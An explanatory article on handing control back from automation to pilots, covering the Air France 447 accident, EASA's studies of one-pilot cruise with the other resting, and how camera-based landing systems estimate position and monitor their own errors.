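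Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of the flight mentally is "flat-out intellectual work". Pilots whose thoughts had drifted more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits Bainbridge's point about knowledge better than her point about manual skill.

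Manual skill can also weaken, though. In Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand without guidance bars. Long-haul pilots, who land much less often, flew it less precisely than short-haul pilots. Both results can be true, because a pilot can become less precise without making an error that matters.

Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2017) had 20 airline pilots recover from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. The pilots followed the recovery procedure less well when the stall surprised them, although they had just practised it. Airlines that test pilots only on announced emergencies therefore measure the later steps of a takeover but miss the earlier ones, which take longest.

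### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain left for a planned rest, and two co-pilots were flying. Eight minutes after he left, ice crystals blocked the aircraft's speed sensors. This account follows the 2012 final report of the French investigators, the BEA.

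The computers could not identify the correct airspeed, so they disconnected the autopilot and automatic thrust. They also switched the flight controls to alternate law, which lacks the protection that normally prevents a stall. The co-pilots had to hand-fly a sensitive aircraft in thin air without a reliable airspeed reading. Neither had trained for manual flying or unreliable airspeed at high altitude. The safe response was to keep the nose angle and thrust about where they had been and wait.

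| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 second | The co-pilot on the right takes control, corrects a roll and pulls the nose up |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| About 30 seconds | The speed on the left display is valid again |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning starts and continues for 54 seconds; the flying pilot adds full thrust and keeps pulling |
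| About 65 seconds | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet, stalled |
| About 97 seconds | The captain returns, and the stall warning stops within seconds |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

The crew noticed the problem at once and identified it correctly within 11 seconds, but they did not understand what their own inputs were doing. The original fault ended after about a minute, when all the speed readings had recovered. By then the aircraft was in a far more dangerous state than the fault itself had caused.

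The equipment made it harder to take back control. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid below 60 knots and silenced the stall warning, so the warning stopped when the stall was deepest. When the co-pilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speed rose above 60 knots and the warning came back. The guidance bars also reappeared at times, indicating that he should pitch up.

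The captain came back with 2 minutes and 46 seconds left. He had missed the climb, which was the key to understanding the situation. He saw that the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute with its nose up and high thrust, but neither he nor the other two men ever said that it had stalled.

Pilots can handle this fault. The BEA looked at 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed in cruise on the same family of aircraft, and the crews kept control in all of them. But several of those crews didn't recognise the fault either, so some of the takeovers went well because the crews did little, which happened to be the right response.

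### One pilot awake, one asleep

Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would regularly put a pilot in the position of that returning captain. One pilot would fly the cruise alone while the other slept, and both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing. According to Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030*, Airbus and the French planemaker Dassault proposed the idea to EASA, which at the time thought it might allow limited solo flying as early as 2027.

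EASA commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether flights on which one pilot flies alone while the other rests could be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, published in June 2025, Zon and Roelen (2025) compared how one pilot and two would handle about 25 situations, from a radio call to a fire. The solo segment would last up to two and a half hours. It could begin only with the autopilot engaged and no serious failures or bad weather expected, and the pilot flying alone would wake the other if the workload became too high.

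People are groggy and think less well just after waking, a state called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. In *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of Sleep Inertia”*, Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) tested how this affects a crew in an Airbus A320 simulator. Five crews arrived at 3 a.m. after less than four hours' sleep on average. The co-pilot then slept in his cockpit seat, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep, while the captain flew.

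For three crews, the researchers cut the rest segment short after 67 minutes by announcing that the destination airport had closed, then triggered an engine fire three minutes later. The other two crews completed the segment, and their engine fire began 40 minutes later.

| Average time from the fire warning | Co-pilot awake about an hour (2 crews) | Co-pilot just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
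| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The urgent actions took almost the same time. Most of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that needed 11 minutes, and clearing the warning isn't urgent. Still, I think this is only weak evidence in favor of the concept.

The captains had been awake throughout and did part of the work. An engine fire also calls for a practised drill, whereas sleep inertia mainly affects reasoning. The woken co-pilots had also been up for about four minutes when the fire started. One of them judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both jobs. The researchers had only five crews, too few for statistical tests.

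Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, looked at harder decisions. Nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator and dealt with a sick passenger on one flight and the loss of two hydraulic systems on another. The resting pilot was the captain, who waited outside, awake, and came back about two minutes after the call. To imitate recovery from sleep, the rules barred the captain from acting or joining in decisions for 15 minutes.

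Five of the nine captains broke the waiting rule on the flight with the sick passenger, and six broke it on the flight with the hydraulic failures, often by starting landing calculations. Several called a fixed waiting time artificial, which was a fair objection because these captains were wide awake. But groggy people judge their own alertness badly, so letting each pilot decide when to rejoin isn't obviously safer.

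The lone pilots completed the hydraulic checklists correctly, though three of them rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot just after the first failure and noticed only because another alert sounded. Another chose a closed airport to divert to, and found the mistake when he explained his plan to the captain. Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, so they flew about an hour farther to a longer runway while the display showed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The researchers couldn't tell whether that was deliberate. No crew faced the same failures with both pilots present from the start, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors a second pilot would have prevented.

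### The hazards the study could not offset

In a normal cockpit, a pilot who collapses has a colleague in the next seat. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Zon and Roelen found no equipment that matches a colleague at this task. Software that monitors for odd inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time, and eye-tracking cameras may struggle with sunglasses and changing light. Cabin crew could check every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

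Complete incapacitation is rare. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, a companion report on whole flights with a single pilot, cite a rate of 0.45 medical cases per 10 million flight hours. But in the project's survey, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, more than 40,000 times that rate. The survey didn't define the term, and much of what the pilots reported was probably tiredness, but drowsiness is still clearly far more common than unconsciousness.

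Solo flying could make drowsiness worse. Four of the five captains in the A320 simulator reported high fatigue while alone, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off. The pilots were not allowed coffee or snacks, and the experiment began in the middle of the night, so it probably exaggerated the effect. However, three in four European pilots also reported microsleep in today's cockpits in a survey by the European Cockpit Association (ECA), a pilots' group (*ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*).

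No procedure has eliminated the risk that sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, will keep a pilot from responding to an emergency in time. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, people have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on a mask in that time. A 15-minute recovery period after waking is also more than three times as long as Air France 447 took to reach the sea.

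The researchers also found no substitute for cross-checking, in which each pilot catches the other's slips. A computer can check predictable tasks, such as whether a selected altitude matches the clearance, but not every decision. Toilet breaks are also a problem, because healthy pilots go a little over two hours between them on average, and the planned segment is longer than that.

Zon and Roelen concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". EASA accepted this finding within the limits of the research and with current cockpits as the reference. It thinks the answer might change in the longer term with a "smart cockpit" that would reduce the pilot's workload, monitor alertness and incapacitation, and deal with security threats. Manufacturers would first have to prove the benefits with data from normal two-pilot flights.

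### What manufacturers and pilots make of it

In support of the idea, Airbus had said new tools would let crews balance work and rest better on long flights, according to The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. That is plausible for the pilot who sleeps, but the study couldn't establish whether the crew as a whole would be less tired.

ALPA (2025), the main North American airline pilots' union, said the result validated the warning that removing a pilot undermines safety. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a joint paper from the international federations of pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argues that the concept is about labour costs and solves no safety problem. It adds that new pilots learn much of the job by sitting next to experienced ones, which participants in the A320 experiment also mentioned.

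These groups have jobs to protect, and ALPA's wording goes further than the evidence. The study did not show that solo cruising is dangerous. It failed to show that it is safe enough, partly because manufacturers hadn't given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. But anyone who wants to remove a working safeguard should have to show that removing it is safe enough, so the pilots are right about the decision.

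EASA has since turned to new technology for cockpits that still have two pilots. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency is moving towards specific requirements for different uses of AI, as developers demonstrate cockpit systems in Cologne.

### Making takeovers easier

Earlier warning helps when a problem builds gradually. On the flight with the sick passenger, pilots who called the captain back early had a lower workload than those who waited. But many worried about waking a captain unnecessarily, so they wanted clear rules for when to call. Early warning is little help with a sudden fault like the one on Air France 447, where ice blocked the sensors within seconds.

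Better displays could have helped that crew more. The speed readings were unreliable, but the angle of attack would have revealed the stall, and the BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an indicator for it. A pilot returning from rest needs other information, such as a summary of what has changed. Niedermeier and Buch also suggest sending system failures automatically to the tablet that calculates landing distance, so that a busy pilot doesn't have to enter them. That would be as useful with two pilots as with one.

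Training works better when pilots can't predict it. In a 2018 experiment by Landman and colleagues, ten pilots practiced handling control problems in a varied, unpredictable order, and ten others practiced in a fixed order. The first group did better when a new problem surprised them. Her team later taught pilots a short routine for calming down and assessing the situation after a surprise. The routine improved their decisions but slowed their response to immediate problems, the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as in the invented example of the quick and careful pilots.

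The remaining option is to give people more to do. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1996 that returning a task to volunteers for ten minutes made them better at catching automation failures afterwards. Since 2013, the FAA has encouraged US airlines to let pilots hand-fly when conditions are suitable. That keeps their handling precise, but Casner's results suggest that handling is the skill that fades least. Pilots would probably gain more from sometimes flying without the map or the guidance bars, or from predicting what the autopilot will do next and checking whether it does. Both take effort, so airlines would have to schedule them for quiet periods and keep the other pilot free to monitor.

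## How does a camera-based landing system work, and can it tell when it is wrong?

A camera-based landing system finds the runway's corners in an image and calculates the aircraft's position from the runway's known dimensions. It can detect some of its own mistakes, mainly those where the corners it found couldn't belong to the real runway. It has trouble detecting mistakes where the corners form a believable runway in the wrong place.

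Airliners have been able to land automatically since the late 1960s, but only with help from the ground. In the instrument landing system (ILS), an aircraft uses signals from radio antennas near the runway to measure how far it is from the correct path, sideways and vertically. For a landing with no pilot input, the runway needs the most precise version, Category III. *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated article from the Airbus research company Acubed, reports that Airbus aircraft use nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have Category III. A camera needs no equipment on the ground, and it still works when someone jams GPS.

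### From one image to a steering command

Take a single image of about 3,000 by 2,000 pixels, the size of those in LARD, a public collection of runway images that many researchers use. From a few kilometres away, the runway fills only a small part of it. A typical system goes through four steps:

1. A detector draws a box around the runway, and the system crops the image to that area. The detector is often a version of YOLO, which some drones use to look for traffic.
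2. A neural network locates the four corners of the runway in the crop.
3. A solver calculates the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation.
4. The flight controls compare the pose with the planned path, which usually descends at three degrees, and correct the difference.

For the second step, the network in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) scores each cell of a coarse grid for each corner. The software turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to calculate a weighted average position. If the network gives 70% to column 10 and 30% to column 11, the software places the corner at 10.3, so the estimate can be finer than the grid.

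The solver works backwards from the corners. It already has their real coordinates from a database, so for any pose it can calculate where they should appear in the image. It then searches for the pose that minimises

Σ (distance between found and calculated corner ÷ σ)²

Here σ is the expected error of each corner in pixels, so the solver gives less weight to corners the network is unsure about.

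The whole network runs at 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop, and its versions had average errors of 0.5 to 0.8 pixels. The true errors may be larger, because the researchers split their images between training and validation at random, which can put the same runway in both sets. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) kept each runway in only one set, because pictures of the same runway are too similar for a fair test.

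### What a two-pixel error costs

In their 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues warn that corner errors of more than two pixels can shift the calculated position by hundreds of metres, mostly along the direction of approach. The cause is that the camera has to judge distance from the runway's apparent size. If f is the focal length in pixels and W the runway's real width, a runway that spans p pixels is at a distance of

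d = f × W ÷ p

Suppose the runway is 45 metres wide and the focal length f is 2,667 pixels, so that a 3,000-pixel image covers about 59 degrees. From 4,000 metres away, the runway spans 30 pixels. If the network places the corners so that it spans 28, the calculated distance is 4,286 metres, which is 286 metres too far. On a three-degree path, that is a height error of 15 metres. If the network instead places the whole runway two pixels to one side, the sideways error at that distance is only 3 metres.

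The distance error shrinks quickly as the aircraft gets closer. At 1,000 metres the runway spans 120 pixels, and losing two of them adds 17 metres to the estimated distance. Using all four corners also helps, since the runway's length gives a second clue to its distance.

The errors are still large in practice. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, ran a common detector and solver on 1,000 images from LARD's second version and got a median position error of 201 metres. When they gave the solver the labelled corners instead of the detector's, the median was still about 70 metres, so the detector didn't cause all of the error.

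The network in the 2026 paper had a median corner error of 1.9 pixels on test images, so the error probably exceeded two pixels in nearly half of them. The mean error was 4.4 pixels because a minority of images had much larger errors. In many of those, the runway was partly hidden or out of frame.

Results are much better close to a familiar runway. Shoouri, Jalili and colleagues (2023) simulated the last 800 metres of approaches to Ann Arbor, Michigan, in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*. Their system compared each image with stored pictures of the same approach, and its average error was 4.4 metres along the track and 0.3 metres sideways. The camera's height estimates were less reliable, so they also tried using a barometer for height.

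### Airbus's test flights and a taxiing network

Airbus tried camera-based landing on a real airliner in its Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL). At first, Acubed's engineers had recordings of only a few landings at Toulouse, and people had marked the runway in a small fraction of the images. The aircraft had recorded its own position and orientation, so they could calculate where the runway appeared in each image and label it automatically. They also generated approaches in a flight simulator, with different weather and deliberately poor flying.

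A network trained only on simulated images could detect the runway from several miles away and usually estimated its distance to within a few percent. It did surprisingly well on real images. Angles were harder to estimate accurately enough, because the vertical scale of an instrument landing system (ILS) covers only 0.7 degrees either side of the path, so an error of 0.1 degrees is large.

In June 2020 Airbus announced that an A350 had taxied, taken off and landed automatically using cameras. The project had made more than 500 test flights, but about 450 only collected video. Six flights, each with five take-offs and landings, tested the automation. These flights showed that the idea works, but even if all 30 landings went perfectly, the true failure rate could have been nearly one in ten.

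For taxiing, a network can estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it is pointing, and a simple controller then steers. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) analyses a system like this for NASA in a flight simulator. Its designers had trained the network on images from 9 a.m. It worked best around midday, but its success rate dropped after 2 p.m., when the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway. A speck of dirt on the lens could also make the network fail, depending on where the speck appeared in the image. A second network performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt.

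He and Schumann turned these findings into rules for a runtime monitor. The system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m., and it switches to the second network when dirt appears in a critical area. Other rules catch an output that jumps around or stays frozen. The monitor ignores brief violations, as ordinary sensor alarms do. Such rules are easy to check, but it would have been hard to foresee the need for one about afternoon shadows before the network failed on them.

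Researchers have since built most parts of the landing system, from detection to steering. *LARD 2.0* (2026) describes camera-only landing as technically feasible but notes that most studies rely on private data or a single simulator. Much of the 2026 research focuses on catching errors during the approach.

### When a network is confident and wrong

For each corner coordinate, the network in the 2025 paper outputs a position and a standard deviation σ. If its errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the true coordinate should be within two standard deviations about 95% of the time. Nobody can label an image with the correct σ, so the network learns it from its own errors. Leaving out constants, training minimises this for each coordinate:

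error² ÷ (2σ²) + ln σ

If the network's error is two pixels, a σ of 0.5 gives a penalty of 7.3, because the network was far too confident. A σ of 10 gives 2.3, and a σ of 2 gives 1.2, the lowest possible for that error. The network therefore gets the lowest penalties when σ matches the size of its usual error on similar images.

Predictions are calibrated if the true value falls inside the stated ranges as often as those ranges predict. The 2025 network was slightly overconfident on its validation images, and Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing each σ by about 20%. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a way to add uncertainty estimates to an already trained detector. The method was well suited to runways, which vary less in shape than many other objects and are less often partly hidden.

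But calibration is an average over all the test images. If the 95% ranges contain the true corner in 950 of 1,000 images, they are perfectly calibrated. Yet the 50 misses could be the only 50 images of wet runways, which would make the ranges useless in the rain.

An image unlike anything in the training data is a bigger problem, because the network hasn't learned what σ to output for it. The network also calculates σ from the same internal features it uses to locate the corners. If it mistakes a sharp, well-lit road for the edge of the runway, σ may be small despite the error. A useful check needs information that the network didn't produce, such as the runway's real shape.

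### Checking the corners against the runway

A satellite navigation receiver needs four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. With more than four, it can check whether the measured distances are consistent, because the distance to a faulty satellite usually doesn't fit the position calculated from the others. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), and the 2025 paper adapts it to runway corners.

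Four corners have two image coordinates each, which makes eight measurements. The pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for orientation, so two degrees of freedom are left for checking. Three corners would give only six measurements, with none left over for checking.

After finding the best pose, the software calculates where the four corners should appear and compares them with where the network found them. The differences are called residuals. It divides each one by its σ, squares the results and adds them up:

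S = Σ (residual ÷ σ)²

If the errors are independent and Gaussian, with the predicted σ, then S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The probability that S exceeds a threshold T on a good image is then

P = e^(−T/2)

For the system to reject only 1% of good images, T must be −2 × ln(0.01) = 9.21. It rejects the corners if S is greater than 9.21. With a σ of one pixel, residuals of half a pixel in all eight coordinates give S = 2, which passes. Residuals of 1.5 pixels give S = 18, which fails.

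The algorithm printed in the 2025 paper appears to have the rule backwards. It calculates the probability density at S and rejects the image if the density is above a threshold. With two degrees of freedom, the density is highest at zero, so this would reject the corners that fit best and accept those that fit worst. This is probably a slip, since the paper's text describes the standard test. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group, gives the correct rule, which is to reject when the residual is too large.

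At 30 images per second, a 1% false alarm rate means a false rejection about every three seconds, if the errors in successive images are independent. Raising T to 27.6 cuts false rejections to one good image in a million, or about one every nine hours, but lets more real faults through. The false alarm rate also depends on σ. If every σ should be 20% larger than it is, as on the validation images, a threshold of 9.21 rejects about 4% of good images instead of 1%, and if every σ is half what it should be, the same threshold rejects 32%. If σ is too large, the test misses faults.

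The check works well when some corners are right and others badly wrong. In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible pose fitted both ends, so S was high. Valentin and colleagues recreated this error across their validation images, and the resulting values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones, which is good evidence that the check detects this one kind of fault.

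### The wrong runway can fit perfectly

The solver finds the pose that best fits the corners, whether or not they are the right ones. If all four are wrong in a way that fits a different pose, the solver returns that pose, the residuals stay small, and the check passes.

Suppose an aircraft is lined up with the right-hand of two identical parallel runways, 400 metres apart, and the network finds the corners of the left-hand one. Those corners fit the expected runway shape perfectly, so the system calculates that the aircraft is 400 metres too far right and steers it towards the wrong runway.

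Runways of different sizes can cause the same problem. A runway 30 metres wide and 2,000 long, seen from 2 kilometres away and 105 metres up, looks the same as one 45 metres wide and 3,000 long seen from 3 kilometres away and 157 metres up. If the database describes the larger runway but the camera is pointed at the smaller one, the system will overestimate both distance and height by 50%, with no residual.

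Confusing runways is a realistic risk. About 64% of the images in LARD's second version come from airports with parallel runways. Valentin and colleagues had to show their 2026 network which runway to look for by putting a small coloured square in the corner of the image, which was red for the left runway, blue for the right and green for the centre. This hint doesn't confirm that the network found the correct runway. Pilots make this mistake too. In 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway beside their runway and flew low over waiting airliners before going around.

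Catching such an error requires information from outside the image. GPS would immediately reveal a 400-metre error, but a camera is most useful when GPS isn't available. A barometric altimeter could reveal the height error in the smaller-runway example, but it wouldn't help with two identical runways side by side.

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate how large an undetected error could be. They call the result a protection level, a limit that the true error should exceed only with a very small, specified probability, even if a fault has gone undetected. The system compares it with the alert limit, the largest error that is safe at that point in the approach. If the alert limit is 50 metres, the system can use the estimated position when the protection level is 30 metres. When the protection level is 80 metres, the system must report that it is unavailable, even though the position may be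 correct.

Without assumptions about what can go wrong, the protection level is infinite, because an error that fits the geometry can be any size. Engineers therefore have to list the possible faults and give each a probability, with a separate allowance for rare combinations they don't check. The protection level is reliable only if that list is sound. For example, a list of single-corner faults wouldn't cover mistaking another runway for the intended one, which shifts all four corners at once.

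### Three kinds of monitor

The residual check covers only the network's output. Dario and colleagues divided monitors into three kinds and tested one of each on a runway detector, which performs the first of the four landing steps.

- **Design domain:** This monitor checks whether the system is operating under the conditions its designers specified, known as the operational design domain. Here it uses other sensors to check that the aircraft is within a cone-shaped region in front of the runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, and isn't tilted too far. The specification also requires clear daylight, but the data contained no weather information to check.
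- **Distribution:** This one looks for out-of-distribution inputs, images unlike the training data. It measures brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the image is). It rejects an image if any of the four is more extreme than in nearly all the training images.
- **Model scope:** This one looks for inputs on which this particular network fails, even if they resemble the training data. It records the values in the network's last layer for correct detections, draws boxes around those values, and rejects a new detection that falls outside the boxes.

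The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were absent from the training data. The detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. The last column of the table gives the share of accepted images on which the detector was wrong, calculated from the published rates.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and accepted | Correct and rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
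| Design domain | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Design domain and model scope | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, the share of images that the system got wrong but still accepted fell by about half, from 20.2% to 10.5%. But the monitors rejected 40.8% of all images, and most of these were ones the system had got right (31.1% of all images). The error rate among the accepted images was therefore 10.5 ÷ 59.2 = 17.7%, only slightly lower than the 20.2% without monitors.

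Together, the monitors rejected 40.8% of the images. This removed wrong results amounting to 9.7% of all images, while rejecting the same number at random would have removed 8.2%. Only the model scope monitor was clearly better than chance. The system was wrong on about 38% of the images that monitor rejected, compared with 22% for the design domain monitor and 21% for the distribution monitor. Adding the distribution monitor to the other two led to many more rejections but did not lower the error rate among the remaining images.

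This comparison is a little unfair to the design domain monitor, which is supposed to reject an image from outside the approved conditions even if the detector gets it right. The distribution monitor also did well in a second test, in which the researchers added blur, fog, noise or excess brightness to the images. With heavy noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the distribution monitor rejected all of them.

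But it was often too cautious. With mild noise, it rejected nearly every image even though the detector was right on 68% of them. It also missed most of the errors caused by a medium level of frosted-glass blur. The model scope monitor did badly on the corrupted images. With heavy noise, it caught fewer than 5 of the 81.6 percentage points of errors, probably because the noise disrupted the internal values it relies on. Monitors that fail together with the system they check are a long-standing problem.

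These figures come from single synthetic images, so they are not failure rates for landings. A real system would see thousands of images on one approach and could compare them. Dario and colleagues also counted a detection as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the total area they covered. The usual requirement is 50%, so some of the detections they counted as wrong would pass in other studies.

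However, 70% may not be strict enough for calculating a position. A box ten pixels wide can be 1.7 pixels too far to one side and still pass, and errors of about that size in the corners can shift the calculated distance by hundreds of metres. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems. How much that matters depends partly on what the aircraft does after a rejection.

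### Looking inside the network

In a 2026 paper, Valentin and colleagues also monitor a network's internal values, but they try to identify what those values represent. Their network divides the cropped image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. Single numbers rarely have a clear meaning, so they used an algorithm to find 512 recurring patterns and described each patch as a combination of at most eight of them.

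They then sorted the patterns into content and style by comparing how often each appeared in the four image sources in LARD's second version, which include a flight simulator and satellite maps. Content patterns appear about equally often in all four, so they probably represent something real, such as a runway edge or the horizon. Style patterns are common in only one or two, so they are more likely to reflect the colours or texture of those sources. The part of the network that locates the corners gave 82% of its weight to content patterns, which suggests that it mostly uses the runway itself.

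That is encouraging but limited evidence. A version of the network without pretraining gave a similar share of its weight (80%) to content, yet its median corner error was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the pretrained network, so the score doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. If all four sources share an incidental feature, such as clear skies, the method will also count that feature as content.

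The monitor rejects an image unless enough of the right patterns are present. It needs only 34 of the 512 patterns, and it achieved an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that it scores a random good image above a random bad one 96% of the time. But the dataset was artificial. The good images contained the whole runway, and the bad ones were crops with all four runway corners outside the frame. The result shows that the monitor can usually detect whether there is a runway to find, but not whether it would detect corner estimates that are three pixels off or that belong to the wrong one of two parallel runways.

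Unlike the residual check, it lets an engineer see which patterns were missing when it rejected an image. That could help certification reviewers and accident investigators.

### Proofs and searches for failure

Engineers would like to prove before a flight that the system is safe, as researchers have done for some of the advice from the ACAS Xu networks. This is harder for a camera-based system because those networks have five inputs, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels provides about 150,000. A proof also needs a mathematical description of the images the camera could produce.

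In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) modeled the camera as a neural network that calculates which pixels the runway's edges cross, given the aircraft's position. They joined it to the network that steers the aircraft, so that a solver could check the two together, and verified that the aircraft would stay out of a specified unsafe region. The solver took an average of 76 seconds for each small region of possible positions, so checking all 4,096 regions at that speed would take more than three and a half days.

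Several simplifications made this check possible. The images were black and white, measured 16 by 16 pixels, and showed only two lines. The simulated aircraft flew at constant speed, always pointed towards the runway, and encountered no wind or image noise. The check covered the next 20 steps, or two seconds of flight. Larger images quickly make the problem harder because, for each runway edge, the camera network needs 68 units per pixel, which is about 17,000 units at 16 by 16 pixels and 3.4 million at 224 by 224.

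More recent work still has to simplify the problem. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) scales runway images down to 32 by 32 pixels and checks a network that only detects whether a runway is visible. *Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (Bansal, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is less limited by image size because it runs a photorealistic simulator instead of analysing the network. It uses sample landings by a small drone, standing in for an air taxi, to calculate a region that should contain the other possible paths with a stated probability. This guarantee applies to the simulator, whose light and weather may differ from those at a real landing site.

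The alternative is falsification, a deliberate search for conditions that make the system fail. Theau and Ducoffe looked for the combination of camera roll and image contrast that gave the largest position error. The usual method, which changes the settings step by step in whichever direction increases the error, did worse than trying settings at random. A method that repeatedly divides the range of settings and keeps only the parts that could contain the worst case eliminated over 80% of the range within ten rounds. It found position errors of more than 1,000 metres. In theory it eventually finds the worst case, provided the detector doesn't switch to another runway, such as a parallel one.

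Shoouri and colleagues tested the complete loop of camera, position estimate and steering. They set limits for speed and path on the final approach, then simulated landings from different distances off the correct path. With perfect position data, the aircraft stayed within the limits when it started up to 6 metres to one side of the path and 7 to the other, and up to 9 metres off the correct height in one direction and 8 in the other. With the camera, these ranges shrank to 4 and 6 metres sideways and 7 and 6 vertically. Their edges also became blurred, so a starting point that worked could be next to one that failed.

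The specification's limits were rough. Two real flights with human pilots, one in an airliner and one in a Cessna, also broke its speed limit, possibly because of noisy measurements. The simulations had no wind, so they provide little evidence about landings in gusty wind. But in some of them the camera system stopped giving reasonable positions, and the landing failed. This usually happened when the aircraft swung so much that the runway left the image, a kind of failure the 2026 interpretability monitor should be good at detecting.

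## What does a takeover requirement demand of a camera-based system?

If a pilot is the fallback for a camera-based landing system, the system has to detect its own failure while the pilot still has time to act. On a normal approach, that time runs out between 160 and 75 feet above the runway, depending on how ready the pilot is. Below that, the aircraft has to complete or abandon the landing by itself.

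### Sixteen seconds from 200 feet

At 140 knots on a three-degree path, an aircraft sinks about 12.4 feet per second. From 200 feet it reaches the runway in 16 seconds, and from 100 feet in eight. Levelling out just before touchdown adds a little time.

The pilot doesn't get all of it. A monitor usually waits for several bad results in a row before it raises an alarm, and the aircraft keeps sinking while the pilot responds. The lowest height at which a takeover request is still useful is

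h = w × (t_monitor + t_pilot) + h_recovery

Here w is the sink rate. Suppose the monitor takes one second. After the pilot pulls up, the aircraft loses about 12 feet before it responds and another 12 while it levels off at a fifth of a g, so h_recovery is about 25 feet.

| Who takes over | Time to respond | Lowest useful request |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with hands on the controls, watching the runway and ready to go around | 3 s | 75 feet |
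| Pilot who responds as quickly as TCAS assumes | 5 s | 100 feet |
| Pilot who first has to work out what is wrong | 10 s | 160 feet |
| Remote pilot who needs 10 seconds, plus 5 seconds of link delay | 15 s | 225 feet |

These response times are assumptions, and a surprised pilot can take much longer.

Runway width, as well as height, limits the time available for a takeover. If a wrong position estimate turns the aircraft three degrees off course, it drifts sideways at 12.4 feet per second and gets from the centreline to the edge of a 45-metre-wide runway in six seconds. If the monitor takes one second to detect the error and the pilot takes five to respond, no time is left.

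Losing the image is less urgent than getting a wrong position from it. Inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, can keep updating the last good position estimate without the image. If the velocity was accurate to 0.1 metres per second when the image disappeared, the estimate drifts by only about 1.6 metres in 16 seconds. A patch of mist therefore needn't trigger a takeover request if the last position was right.

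A takeover requirement is easier to meet during taxiing because the aircraft can stop. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, describes a hypothetical camera system that reads airport signs from up to 75 metres away within half a second. One version warns the pilot about a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the pilot doesn't react. At 20 knots, the aircraft needs 27 metres to stop when braking at 0.2 g, and it travels another 5 metres while the system processes the image. If the sign is detected at 75 metres, the pilot has about four seconds to respond before the system has to brake.

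### When nearly every request is false

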